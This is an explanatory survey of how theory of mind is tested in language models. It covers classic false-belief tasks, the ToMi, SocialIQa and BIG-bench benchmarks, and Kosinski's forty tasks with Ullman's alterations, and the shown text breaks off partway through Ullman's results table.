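# Testing theory of mind in language models: benchmark suites and adapted psychological tests

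## Theory of mind, the false-belief task, and the two ways of testing language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. People use it, for example, when they notice that a colleague has not yet heard the news. Psychologists have studied it in apes, children and adults since the late 1970s, often with short stories in which a character believes something untrue. More recently, researchers have given the same kind of story to language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Some researchers build benchmark suites, which are large fixed sets of scenarios with automatic scoring. Others create adapted tests by rewriting existing developmental or clinical tests as text prompts. Both approaches take their materials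 from developmental psychology and share many of its problems.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to themselves and to others. They chose the word "theory" because an observer has to infer mental states, which nobody can observe directly, and because those inferences yield predictions about what someone will do.

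Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that hung overhead or lay outside the cage, sometimes with a box in the way. The trainer paused the tape in its last seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not cue her. Sarah picked the right photograph on 21 of 24 trials. Her three errors all came on one problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks off the box before he could move it.

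Premack and Woodruff took Sarah's choices to mean that she thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that this experiment could not prove this. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence of actions and chosen the picture that completed it, or she might have chosen what she would have done in the actor's place.

Several commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a more general difficulty. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) illustrates it with an example. An observer who knows there is chocolate in a basket sees someone looking for food and correctly predicts that the person will look in the basket. The observer needed to know only where the chocolate was, not what the person thought. When a character's belief is true, predictions based on the belief match those based on the actual state of the world,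 so a test-taker who simply reports the world scores full marks. The predictions differ only when the character is wrong about something.

### The unexpected-transfer task

In a false-belief task, a character believes something the test-taker knows is false, and the test-taker has to answer from the character's belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic version in 1983. A boy, Maxi, puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The test-taker has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi still believes it is there.

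Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine on two such sketches. None of the 3–4-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds, according to the paper's abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry. Forgetting does not explain most of the failures, since children in the middle group who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases.

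Most people now know the task in the simpler form introduced in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). It uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" Two control questions follow, one about where the marble really is and one about where it was at the beginning. Without them, a wrong answer might only mean that the child had not followed the story.

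In the 1985 experiment, every child answered both control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed. All 16 pointed to the marble's actual location. When the experimenter repeated the story with the marble hidden in his own pocket, these children pointed to the pocket, which rules out the possibility that they had chosen the box simply because they liked it.

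Younger children without autism make the same mistake. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of false-belief tasks and found that preschoolers move from below chance to above chance as they get older. A child who guessed between cupboard and drawer would be right about half the time, but three-year-olds do worse because they typically name the place where the chocolate really is.

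The false belief prevents anyone from passing by simply naming the object's real location, but it doesn't rule out always naming the first location, which is the correct answer in the standard story. Control questions about memory and reality do not catch this habit. A true-belief control does, using a closely matched story in which the character's belief is correct. For example, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer becomes the box. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) argue in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that a fair assessment has to count both versions, because only someone who can switch answers between them is using what Sally saw. In work on language models, a shortcut is a surface pattern that yields right answers without tracking anyone's mental state, and much of the literature is about finding and removing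 shortcuts.

The task also requires abilities that have little to do with understanding minds. Bloom and German point out that the child has to follow two characters through a narrative, remember both locations, and understand that the question is about where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Psychologists call these requirements auxiliary demands, and they can be hard for young children to meet. In the false-photograph task, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and then asks what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, although nobody in it believes anything false. Bloom and German concluded that passing a false-belief task is informative about a child's grasp of other minds, but failing one is weak evidence about it. Researchers still dispute whether a pass is equally informative when the test-taker is a language model.

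### Unexpected contents and second-order beliefs

A second standard task uses a misleading container instead of a moved object. The experimenter shows a child a crayon box and asks what is inside. The child says crayons, but the box turns out to hold birthday candles. The experimenter then asks what another person, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. Other versions put a pencil in a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, so many papers call this the Smarties task.

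Researchers can also use the same box to ask children what they themselves thought was inside before it was opened. Three-year-olds often deny that they ever expected crayons. Wellman and colleagues had found no significant difference between performance on this question and on the one about another person's belief. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, examined a larger set of studies, along with data on more than 1,200 preschoolers from a single laboratory, and found a significant difference that depended on age. Three-year-olds did better on the question about their own earlier belief, while older children did better on the question about someone else. The question about another person is easy to adapt for a language model because it needs only a written story. The question about one's own earlier belief is harder to adapt because the model would first have to be fooled.

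All of these questions concern first-order beliefs, which are what A believes about the world. A second-order belief is what A believes that B believes. Premack and Woodruff had set aside beliefs about beliefs as too complex for their purposes, remarking that about four layers are enough to make human beings uncomfortable. Perner and Wimmer wrote the first second-order task for children in 1985. *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) gives an abridged version in which John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and then go their separate ways. Someone tells each of them that the truck has moved to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. The child is asked where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream. The correct answer is the park, even though Mary will go to the church, because John doesn't know that she has heard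 about the move. Children usually begin to pass such tasks between five and seven, a year or more after they begin to pass first-order tasks.

Wrong answers to a second-order question can be more informative than right ones if the story makes different errors lead to different answers. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) uses such stories. In its example, Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, and Murat sees her through the window without her noticing. Later, while both children are out of the room, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The experimenter asks, "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look for the chocolate?"

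| Answer | The question it really answers | Level of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| TV stand | Where is the chocolate? | none about minds |
| Toy box | Where will Murat look? | first-order |
| Drawer | Where does Ayla think Murat will look? | second-order (correct) |

Without the mother's intervention, the answer "toy box" would be ambiguous, because it would fit both the real location and Murat's belief. Arslan and colleagues tested 72 children aged five and six, and 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% gave the chocolate's real location. Most of the children who answered wrongly were therefore reasoning about what Murat believed, but not about what someone else thought he believed.

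### From fine-tuning to prompting

Researchers were already using false-belief stories with neural networks before large language models existed. In 2017 and 2018, they trained networks with a built-in memory on data sets of stories modelled on those used in psychology. Simple rules of thumb could solve many of the questions, so in 2019 other researchers made the stories more varied to block these shortcuts. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) briefly surveys this early work and treats BERT, a language model from 2019, as the start of the next period.

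BERT was trained to fill in words masked out of ordinary text. This gave it a good deal of information about language but no way to answer a question about Sally. To get answers, researchers fine-tuned it. They collected many examples, each with a story, a question and the correct answer, and added a small component that turned the network's internal state into a choice among the possible answers. They then trained the whole model, including the new component, on these examples, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, and measured its accuracy on examples they had held back.

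Fine-tuning suits a benchmark with thousands of items but is close to useless for a psychological test, which may consist of a single story or, in the case of one clinical test of figurative speech and white lies, seven. A researcher would learn nothing by training a model on seven items and testing it on the same seven. The researcher could train it on other false-belief stories instead, but the score would then partly reflect that training, including any regularity the stories shared. For example, if the right answer were always the container mentioned first, the model could learn only to choose that container.

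Prompting removed the need for a training set. From about the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, researchers could give a model the task as text and read its continuation, without changing the model's weights. The prompt may include a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). One story is enough to get an answer, so a psychologist with no machine-learning equipment could quickly try out a forty-year-old test.

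How to phrase the prompt depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict text, so if it is given the story and a question, it may continue with more questions or unrelated text instead of an answer. Researchers therefore tend to give it an unfinished sentence, such as "Sally will look for the ball in the", and see which word it produces next. Those with access to the model's internal probabilities can instead check whether "basket" or "box" is the likelier continuation. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions, typically by rewarding the kinds of responses that people rank highest, so researchers can ask it the question in roughly the same words they would use with a child. Many newer models have also been trained to reason through a problem at length before answering.

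Comparisons across the years therefore need care. A fine-tuned BERT and a prompted chatbot may be scored on the same stories, but BERT's score measures what a network can learn from thousands of examples of the task, while the chatbot's measures how well it does a task that nobody set out to teach it. Even so, retellings of the Sally and Anne story are common online, so a model trained on web text was very probably trained on some of them. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data is called contamination.

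### The two approaches

Looking back over the period since BERT, van Duijn and colleagues saw roughly two approaches to testing theory of mind in language models.

Five works are classed as large benchmark suites that bring together many scenarios. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap and colleagues, 2022) examines the limits of large models' social intelligence. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) is a vast collection of tasks from hundreds of contributors, and only a small part of it concerns theory of mind. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) generates its problems from a formal logic of who knows what. The other two are *ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) and *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira and colleagues, 2023), which stress-tests earlier successes.

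The list of studies that modify standardised developmental or clinical tests is longer and more mixed. Kosinski (2023) suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in large models, and Ullman (2023) responded by showing that small changes to the stories made a model fail. Brunet-Gouet, Vidal and Roux (2023) treated ChatGPT as a single clinical case and tested it on hints, false beliefs, false photographs and the Strange Stories, a test of non-literal speech. Marchetti and colleagues (2023) also wrote about ChatGPT, and Moghaddam and Honey (2023) looked for prompts that would raise scores. The last two entries are general reports on new models, by Bubeck and colleagues (2023) on an early GPT-4 and by Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) on Google's PaLM, and the PaLM report in particular fits the category loosely. Van Duijn's group placed its own experiment, which compared eleven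 models with schoolchildren, in this second tradition.

The division is rough, as its makers acknowledge, and tests on both sides of it draw on psychology. *ToMChallenges* and several other benchmarks build their items from the Sally-Anne and Smarties tasks, and Kosinski's and Ullman's stories descend from the same two tasks. By 2026, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, were instead sorting the field into three groups: tests and benchmarks derived from experimental psychology, alternative tests designed for language models, and attempts to improve performance. They now group Kosinski's study with the benchmarks and have moved Moghaddam and Honey's to the third group.

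The two approaches still differ in how researchers use the stories. A benchmark may have thousands of items, so a single odd one hardly affects the result, but a computer has to mark them, which favours multiple-choice or one-word answers. An adapted test may have only a dozen items, so researchers can ask "Why?" and have people grade the explanation, but one badly worded story can change the overall result.

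Large and small tests also tend to use different controls. With a large set, it is easy to produce many versions of each story and to counterbalance them, which means varying irrelevant features, such as which location comes last in the text, so that they cannot predict the answer. Researchers who build small tests more often write their variants by hand, changing the names and objects or inventing a new scene around the same false belief, though some also counterbalance.

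Human scores are easier to get for adapted psychological tests than for benchmarks. Psychologists have decades of results from children on these tests, which are also short enough to give to a new group of children. Researchers who adapt one therefore usually have a human baseline, meaning scores from people who took the same items. Benchmarks with thousands of questions are too long for children, so builders who want a human baseline generally have to recruit adults, often for only a sample of the items. Researchers using some early benchmarks compared models mainly with one another.

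## SocialIQa and ToMi: benchmark scores from BERT to GPT-3

In 2022, researchers tested GPT-3 on two sets of questions from 2019, ToMi and SocialIQa, and it did badly on both. ToMi contains computer-generated stories modeled on the Sally-Anne test. SocialIQa contains questions that crowd workers wrote about everyday situations, such as what someone will want to do after spilling food on the floor. ToMi was based on earlier stories for a different kind of network, and the flaws in those stories explain much of its design.

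### False-belief stories for memory networks

A memory network stores each sentence of a story in its own slot and answers a question using mainly the sentences that match it best. It turns the question into a vector *u* and each sentence *i* into a vector *m*ᵢ. The weight on sentence *i* is exp(*u*·*m*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*u*·*m*ⱼ) over all sentences *j*, so the weights add up to one.

Facebook had released twenty toy tasks for memory-augmented networks, called bAbI, but none involved beliefs. *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) introduced stories in the same style about Sally, Anne and some milk. Some training stories stated what Sally believed and asked where she searched. The test stories described only actions and came in true-belief and false-belief versions.

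A network trained on the stories with stated beliefs passed the false-belief test and failed the true-belief one. It seemed to have learned to name the container mentioned in the same sentence as Sally. In the test stories, that container is always where Sally first put the milk, which is the wrong answer if she stays and watches Anne move it.

Even after training on stories just like the test ones, the network had a median accuracy of only about 55% on both versions. Grant and colleagues then gave it a separate memory for each character, containing only the sentences that character had witnessed. After training on a mixture of all the story types, the modified network was nearly perfect on both tests. But the researchers had specified who witnessed what, and working that out is a large part of the task.

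*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) added second-order beliefs and the control questions that psychologists ask children. A program generated the stories by filling fixed patterns with different people, objects and containers. In the paper's examples, the milk starts in the fridge and Anne moves it to the pantry. Sally watches in the true-belief story and is out of the room in the false-belief story. In the second-order story, Sally is also out of the room while Anne moves the milk, but she comes back after Anne has left and sees where it is, because all the containers are transparent, and Anne does not know that Sally has seen it.

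| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for it? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

When each story contained a single episode, the best versions of all four networks in the study scored 100%. This is less impressive than it sounds because the paper's three example stories have four, five and seven sentences, so a program could tell them apart by counting sentences and then look up the answers in the table.

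When Nematzadeh and colleagues combined several episodes, overall accuracy fell to between 82% and 94%, and no network met their standard of 95% across the whole set. When they also inserted irrelevant sentences at random, the most accurate network dropped from 94% to 77%. All four networks also did poorly on the question about where the milk was at the beginning, which requires only remembering a past state of the world, not reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

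### How ToMi builds a story

ToMi comes from Le, Boureau and Nickel, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019). Their program still writes stories from templates, but it varies them and mixes in distracting sentences, so that the form of a story no longer gives away its type. As it writes, it keeps a record of what every character believes. In one story it works roughly like this:

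| Event | Where the banana is | Noah's belief | Nathan's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah and Nathan enter the garden | not yet stated | none | none |
| Evelyn likes the pumpkin (a distraction) | not yet stated | none | none |
| The banana is in the basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Nathan leaves the garden | basket | basket | basket |
| Noah moves the banana to the suitcase | suitcase | suitcase | basket |

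Most of the answers are in the final row. The banana is really in the suitcase (reality question) and started in the basket (memory question). Nathan will look in the basket and Noah in the suitcase (first-order questions). Noah saw Nathan leave before the move, so he thinks Nathan will look in the basket (second-order question).

The records also show each story's type, so the program can discard surplus stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief ones. Other stories are exceptions to simple rules a model might rely on. In one, Carter sees Elizabeth move the slippers before he leaves the cellar, so a model that takes any departure as a sign of a false belief will get the answer wrong.

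Le and colleagues introduced a stricter measure called "story accuracy", according to a survey of theory-of-mind benchmarks by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025). It gives a model credit for a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly. A model that always names the first location, or always the last, therefore gets no credit for a story like Noah's. Most later studies, including the one that tested GPT-3, still report the share of individual questions answered correctly.

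### SocialIQa and what BERT learned from it

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists ToMi as a test of first- and second-order beliefs, and SocialIQa as a test of intentions and emotions. In the examples printed in *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), nobody is mistaken about anything, so a test-taker who knows how such situations usually go can answer without working out what anyone believes.

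The researchers started from ATOMIC, a database of 24,000 short events with their likely causes and effects. A crowd worker turned one event, a person spilling something all over the floor, into a sentence about Alex spilling food. Another expanded the sentence into a short scene, adapted a ready-made question ("What will Alex want to do next?"), and wrote two right answers and two wrong ones.

People who deliberately write wrong answers for multiple-choice tests tend to leave traces in the wording or tone that a model can learn to spot. Sap and colleagues therefore collected more wrong answers by showing workers the same scene with a different question, such as what Alex needed to do *before* this, and asking for right answers to that. "Get ready to eat" is a sensible answer to the new question but a wrong one to the original. Answers collected this way were closer in emotional tone to the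 correct answers than the deliberately wrong ones were.

Each SocialIQa item had one right answer and two wrong ones. Additional workers then answered the items, three per training item and five per development or test item, and the researchers kept an item only if a majority agreed. The right answer is whatever most people would say, rather than something that follows from the events of the story as in ToMi, and this is probably the only workable standard for a question about how someone feels. SocialIQa has 37,588 questions: 33,410 for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for the final test.

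To fine-tune BERT, the researchers made three texts, each joining the scene and the question with one of the three answers. BERT turned each text into a vector *h*, and the added component turned the vector into a score, *l* = *W*₂ tanh(*W*₁*h*), where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weights learned in training. A softmax function converted the three scores into probabilities that add up to one.

BERT-large scored 64.5% on the SocialIQa test set, where guessing would give 33.3%. People who had not worked on the items scored 84.4% on a sample of 900. On the development set, BERT-large scored 66.0% and people scored 86.9%.

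The researchers retrained BERT with parts of each item missing, which helps show how much of its score reflects reasoning about people. It scored 52.7% without the scene, 52.1% without the question, and 45.5% with only the three answers, about 12 points above chance. A model could therefore get over a third of BERT's advantage over guessing from the answers alone, so the borrowed wrong answers had evidently not removed every clue.

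The researchers suspected that BERT had mostly learned which words go together, and its mistakes fit that explanation. In one item, Alex beats Aubrey, who is older and stronger, at arm wrestling, and the question asks how Alex feels. BERT chose "ashamed", which fits Aubrey instead. In another, Remy is checking into a hotel, and BERT predicted that Remy would next want to arrive at a hotel, which has already happened.

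The SocialIQa paper also estimated from BERT's learning curve that the model would need nearly a million training examples to pass 80%. The estimate applied only to BERT, and by 2021 a newer model fine-tuned on the same data had reached 83%.

### GPT-3 on both sets

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) used prompting instead of fine-tuning. They tested three sizes of GPT-3 (Ada, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest). Each prompt contained some worked examples, then the new scene or story and its question. The researchers computed the probability the model assigned to each candidate answer as a continuation and counted the most probable one as its choice, rather than asking it to write a reply. Other prompt formats made little difference.

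The SocialIQa test used the 1,954 development questions, each given with 0 to 35 worked examples of the same kind. Davinci's best score was 55%, with 35 examples, only about one percentage point higher than with 10. That best score was more than 30 points below the human score and nearly 30 below that of the best fine-tuned model.

Davinci did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the person driving the action than on questions about anyone else. In one question, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children. Davinci answered that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do. Three years earlier, BERT, which was trained very differently, had made the same mistake on the question about the arm-wrestling match. Davinci did worst on questions about what someone needed to do beforehand, a type on which BERT had done relatively well.

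ToMi's public code incorrectly stored the object's real location as the answer to some false-belief questions. Removing these questions cut the development set from 5,994 items to 5,170. From the rest, Sap and colleagues drew 519 questions about facts and 1,342 about beliefs, each with two possible answers. They gave the model between 2 and 24 worked examples. For the belief questions, half of the examples involved true beliefs and half involved false ones.

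Davinci answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly but only 55–60% of the belief questions. The smaller models never scored above 55% on belief questions, and giving more than four examples did not substantially improve results. Davinci was somewhat better at first-order than second-order questions, though the gap narrowed with 24 examples.

Even 60% may overstate Davinci's ability, because always naming the object's last location would have scored 58%. That answer is correct for true beliefs, which were the subject of 778 of the 1,342 belief questions. With around four examples in the prompt, Davinci tended to name the most recent location, which raised its true-belief score and lowered its false-belief score.

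Bloom and German had warned that failing a false-belief task is weak evidence of a poor grasp of minds, since children may fail for other reasons. Davinci's answers to the factual questions partly address this concern, because they show that it could clearly follow where the objects were. The researchers also argued that if ToMi contains surface patterns that make it easier, a low score is even stronger evidence that a model lacks theory of mind, while a high score would need much more scrutiny. They regarded passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for theory of mind.

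They traced GPT-3's weakness to what they called static text, meaning books, news and encyclopedia articles written for a general audience. Writers leave out what readers already know, including much everyday social knowledge. A text shows the words its author chose, but not the author's intention or the alternatives the author rejected. It also doesn't show how a listener reacted, which is how people learn whether others have understood them. Most texts also follow one main character and include less about what everyone else thinks.

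The last of these points has some support because it predicts the gap between main and secondary characters in SocialIQa. It explains less about ToMi, whose characters walk in and out of rooms. The researchers presented the whole account as speculation and did not train a model to test it. They suggested training on dialogue or on texts that state characters' thoughts explicitly, designing networks to keep better track of people, and letting models learn through interaction. They doubted that making models larger would be enough.

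### What later models score

In March 2023, Sap and colleagues added results for newer OpenAI models on 400 questions from the two sets, without worked examples. GPT-4 scored 79.3% on SocialIQa, within ten points of human accuracy, but it still scored 7 points lower on questions about secondary characters. On ToMi's belief questions it scored only 59%, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 60%. They took this as evidence against Kosinski's claim, based on forty false-belief tasks, that theory of mind had emerged in large models.

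The question format also affected scores. One version of GPT-3.5 scored 55% on SocialIQa when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers, and 60% when they labeled the answers A, B and C and asked for a letter. They could test GPT-4 only with the second format, so some of its lead over the original GPT-3 may come from the format.

SocialIQa remains in use. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) includes it as a social-reasoning task and treats a good score as a sign of "some social common-sense reasoning ability". That is reasonable for a near-human score if the model has not already seen the correct answers, but it would be too generous for a score around 50%, given how well BERT scored from the answer choices alone.

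On ToMi, later models have improved a great deal. *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 74.0% for GPT-4o, 97.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 98.3% for GPT-5. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gives a less flattering picture of somewhat older models. It uses a paraphrased version of ToMi and separates the two kinds of belief:

| Model | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Average (%) |
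|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

The last three models reason at length before answering, and "high effort" is the setting that allows the most reasoning. o3-mini's high score on false beliefs doesn't show that it mastered the task, because a model that always named the object's first location would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones, and o3-mini's results are close to that. GPT-4o, like GPT-3, did better on true beliefs than on false ones. Averages hide these opposite biases. GPT-5's average of 98.3% is convincing mainly because neither bias could produce so high a score on a balanced set. It could still reflect patterns specific to ToMi, whose code has been public for years, and later benchmarks were designed to expose such shortcuts.

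### BIG-bench

SocialIQa is also part of BIG-bench, which Srivastava and hundreds of other contributors assembled. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes more than 200 tasks, including finding a winning chess move, guessing a film from a string of emojis and playing a part in a mock trial. The organisers wanted tasks that made sense to people, that existing models could not solve, and that a model could not solve by "memorizing the internet". They prompted models of several sizes with few or no examples, and also gave the tasks to people, who could search the web.

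The BIG-bench paper's stated aim, in its subtitle, is "quantifying and extrapolating" what language models can do, and for that purpose a social-reasoning task is one data point among many. The main paper does not discuss the SocialIQa results. Sap and colleagues found them in the project's online code repository, where the best scores were 45% for BIG-G, a Google model, and 73% for PaLM, a larger one. A psychologist could not tell from these scores whether the models confused Aubrey with Tracey.

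The PaLM and BIG-G scores allow a comparison across models that few research groups could have run themselves, since neither model was public. Sap and colleagues cited both scores as further evidence that large models struggle with SocialIQa, because both were below human performance. But PaLM scored 18 points higher than GPT-3's best result and 28 points higher than BIG-G. This fits poorly with their expectation that larger models would not do drastically better, though PaLM differed from the others in more than size.

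Publishing so many tasks in one place also made it easy for them to end up in training data. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training set included some BIG-bench material. BIG-bench contains the SocialIQa development questions, on which GPT-4 scored 79.3%, and Sap and colleagues declined to conclude from that score that GPT-4 was close to human performance.

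## Kosinski's forty false-belief tasks and Ullman's altered versions

In a February 2023 preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University made the claim that Sap and colleagues disputed. He based it on a much smaller test than ToMi. Later that month Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, responded with altered versions of two of Kosinski's stories. Kosinski then revised the test, and the journal *PNAS* published the new version of the paper in October 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. It has a more cautious title, stricter scoring and much lower scores for the older models.

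### Sixteen prompts for one task

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) sets out the final test in full. It has twenty unexpected-contents tasks and twenty unexpected-transfer tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original false-belief stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021, so contamination is unlikely.

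In one contents task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but does not look inside. The story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so the model cannot find the answer by counting words. The model completes two sentences, starting afresh each time. In one, Sam opens the bag and "can clearly see that it is full of" something, which checks whether the model has followed the story. In the other, she phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something, which tests whether the model can predict her belief. The first word of the completion normally decides the score.

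Three true-belief controls go with each false-belief story. To see how firmly GPT-4 held to its answers on the bag story, Kosinski had it complete each sentence 1,000 times:

| Version | What changes | Correct answer for Sam's belief | GPT-4's correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | nothing | chocolate | 100% |
| Open container | Sam looks inside before reading the label | popcorn | 88.5% |
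| Correct label | the label says "popcorn" | popcorn | 99.7% |
| Informed protagonist | a cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes it | popcorn | 99.6% |

A model that always repeats the label gets the false-belief and correct-label versions right and the other two wrong. A model that always names the real contents passes all three controls but fails the false-belief story. The transfer tasks have similar controls. In one story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. In the controls, John watches the move, Mark phones him about it afterwards, or Mark puts the cat back where it was.

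Kosinski also reversed all four versions by swapping the label and the contents, or the two locations. That makes eight stories with two prompts each, and a model had to answer all sixteen prompts correctly to get credit for the task.

He also fed the two example stories to GPT-4 one sentence at a time. Before the cat story gave the cat's location, GPT-4 favoured the box as the place John would look. Once John had put the cat in the basket, the probability of "basket" rose to about 100%, and it stayed there after Mark moved the cat. This pattern rules out a fixed preference for one container, but not a habit of naming the first location.

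### The scores, before and after revision

Kosinski tested eleven models. Those with up to 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) solved 5%, while GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski said matched the performance of six-year-old children.

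GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks but only 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski reports this gap as statistically significant (p = .01), but his test statistic matches a count of 80 tasks, not 40. With twenty tasks of each kind, the same test gives a p-value of about .07. His confidence interval for GPT-4's overall score, 66% to 84%, is too narrow for the same reason. With forty tasks, it is roughly 62% to 88%. GPT-4's lead over the older models is large enough to remain after this correction.

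The older models scored far higher in the preprint. In the March 2023 version, davinci-002 solved 70% of the tasks and was the model that matched six-year-olds. Davinci-003 solved about 90%, which Kosinski compared with seven-year-olds. The first version, a month earlier, had put it level with nine-year-olds. In the preprint, a task consisted of only a false-belief story and its reversal. Journal reviewers asked for changes to the stories, which lowered davinci-003's score to 60%. Adding true-belief controls lowered it to 20%, below the average for three-year-olds. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%.

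Some papers still cite figures from earlier versions of Kosinski's paper. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) repeats the first version's claim that davinci-003 solved 93% of the tasks, performing at the level of a nine-year-old. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives 35% for davinci-003 and 90% for GPT-4, apparently from an intermediate version.

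### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a score

Suppose a model answers each prompt correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent of one another. It then solves a sixteen-prompt task with probability *p*¹⁶:

| Accuracy per prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two answers) | 0.0015% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 85% |

The rule makes a model very unlikely to pass a task by guessing. It also turns small differences in per-prompt accuracy between good models into large differences in score. By the formula, davinci-003's 20% corresponds to about 90% accuracy per prompt, and GPT-4's 75% to about 98%.

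Kosinski treats davinci-003's lower score after he added the controls as a sign that superficial patterns had been helping the older models. But the score could have fallen simply because each task then had more prompts to get right. Without the controls a task has four prompts, and a model that solves 60% of such tasks is right on about 88% of prompts. If it were as accurate on the twelve new prompts, it would solve 13% of the full tasks, and davinci-003 solved 20%. A model that had merely learned that characters in false-belief stories are always wrong would find the controls harder than those stories, but the lower score is no evidence that davinci-003 did.

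The sixteen prompts in a task are only approximately independent, because they share characters and objects, and a model that misreads one version may well misread the others. The whole test has 640 prompts, so a model with 95% accuracy makes 32 errors. It solves 95% of the tasks if those errors all fall in two tasks, but only 20% if they fall in 32 different ones. A model that ignored what the cousin told Sam, and made the same mistake in every task, would answer fourteen of every sixteen prompts correctly but solve no tasks, whereas the formula predicts 12%. The comprehension prompts are also easier than the belief prompts, so using a single value of *p* for both is a simplification.

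The comparison with six-year-olds has the same problem. Kosinski took the children's scores from a meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, who pooled ordinary false-belief tasks. He acknowledges that his scoring is stricter than is usual with children. A child who answered 75% of belief questions correctly would get eight in a row right only about one time in ten. GPT-4's 75% is therefore better than a child's 75%, at least on written stories of this kind. Similarly, davinci-003's 20% does not show that it performs worse than a three-year-old.

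### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the preprint's stories about the bag and the cat and tested them on davinci-003, the preprint's best model. He followed Kosinski's procedure, giving the model a story and an unfinished sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of" and recording the probability of each completion. On the original stories, the model had given the right answers, "chocolate" and "basket", with probabilities of 98% or 99%. Each alteration removes the reason for the false belief, except the last, which asks about someone who never had a false belief.

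| Story | Alteration | Expected answer | Davinci-003's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate (95%) |
| Bag | Sam cannot read | anything but chocolate | chocolate (98%) |
| Bag | A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | popcorn | chocolate (97%) |
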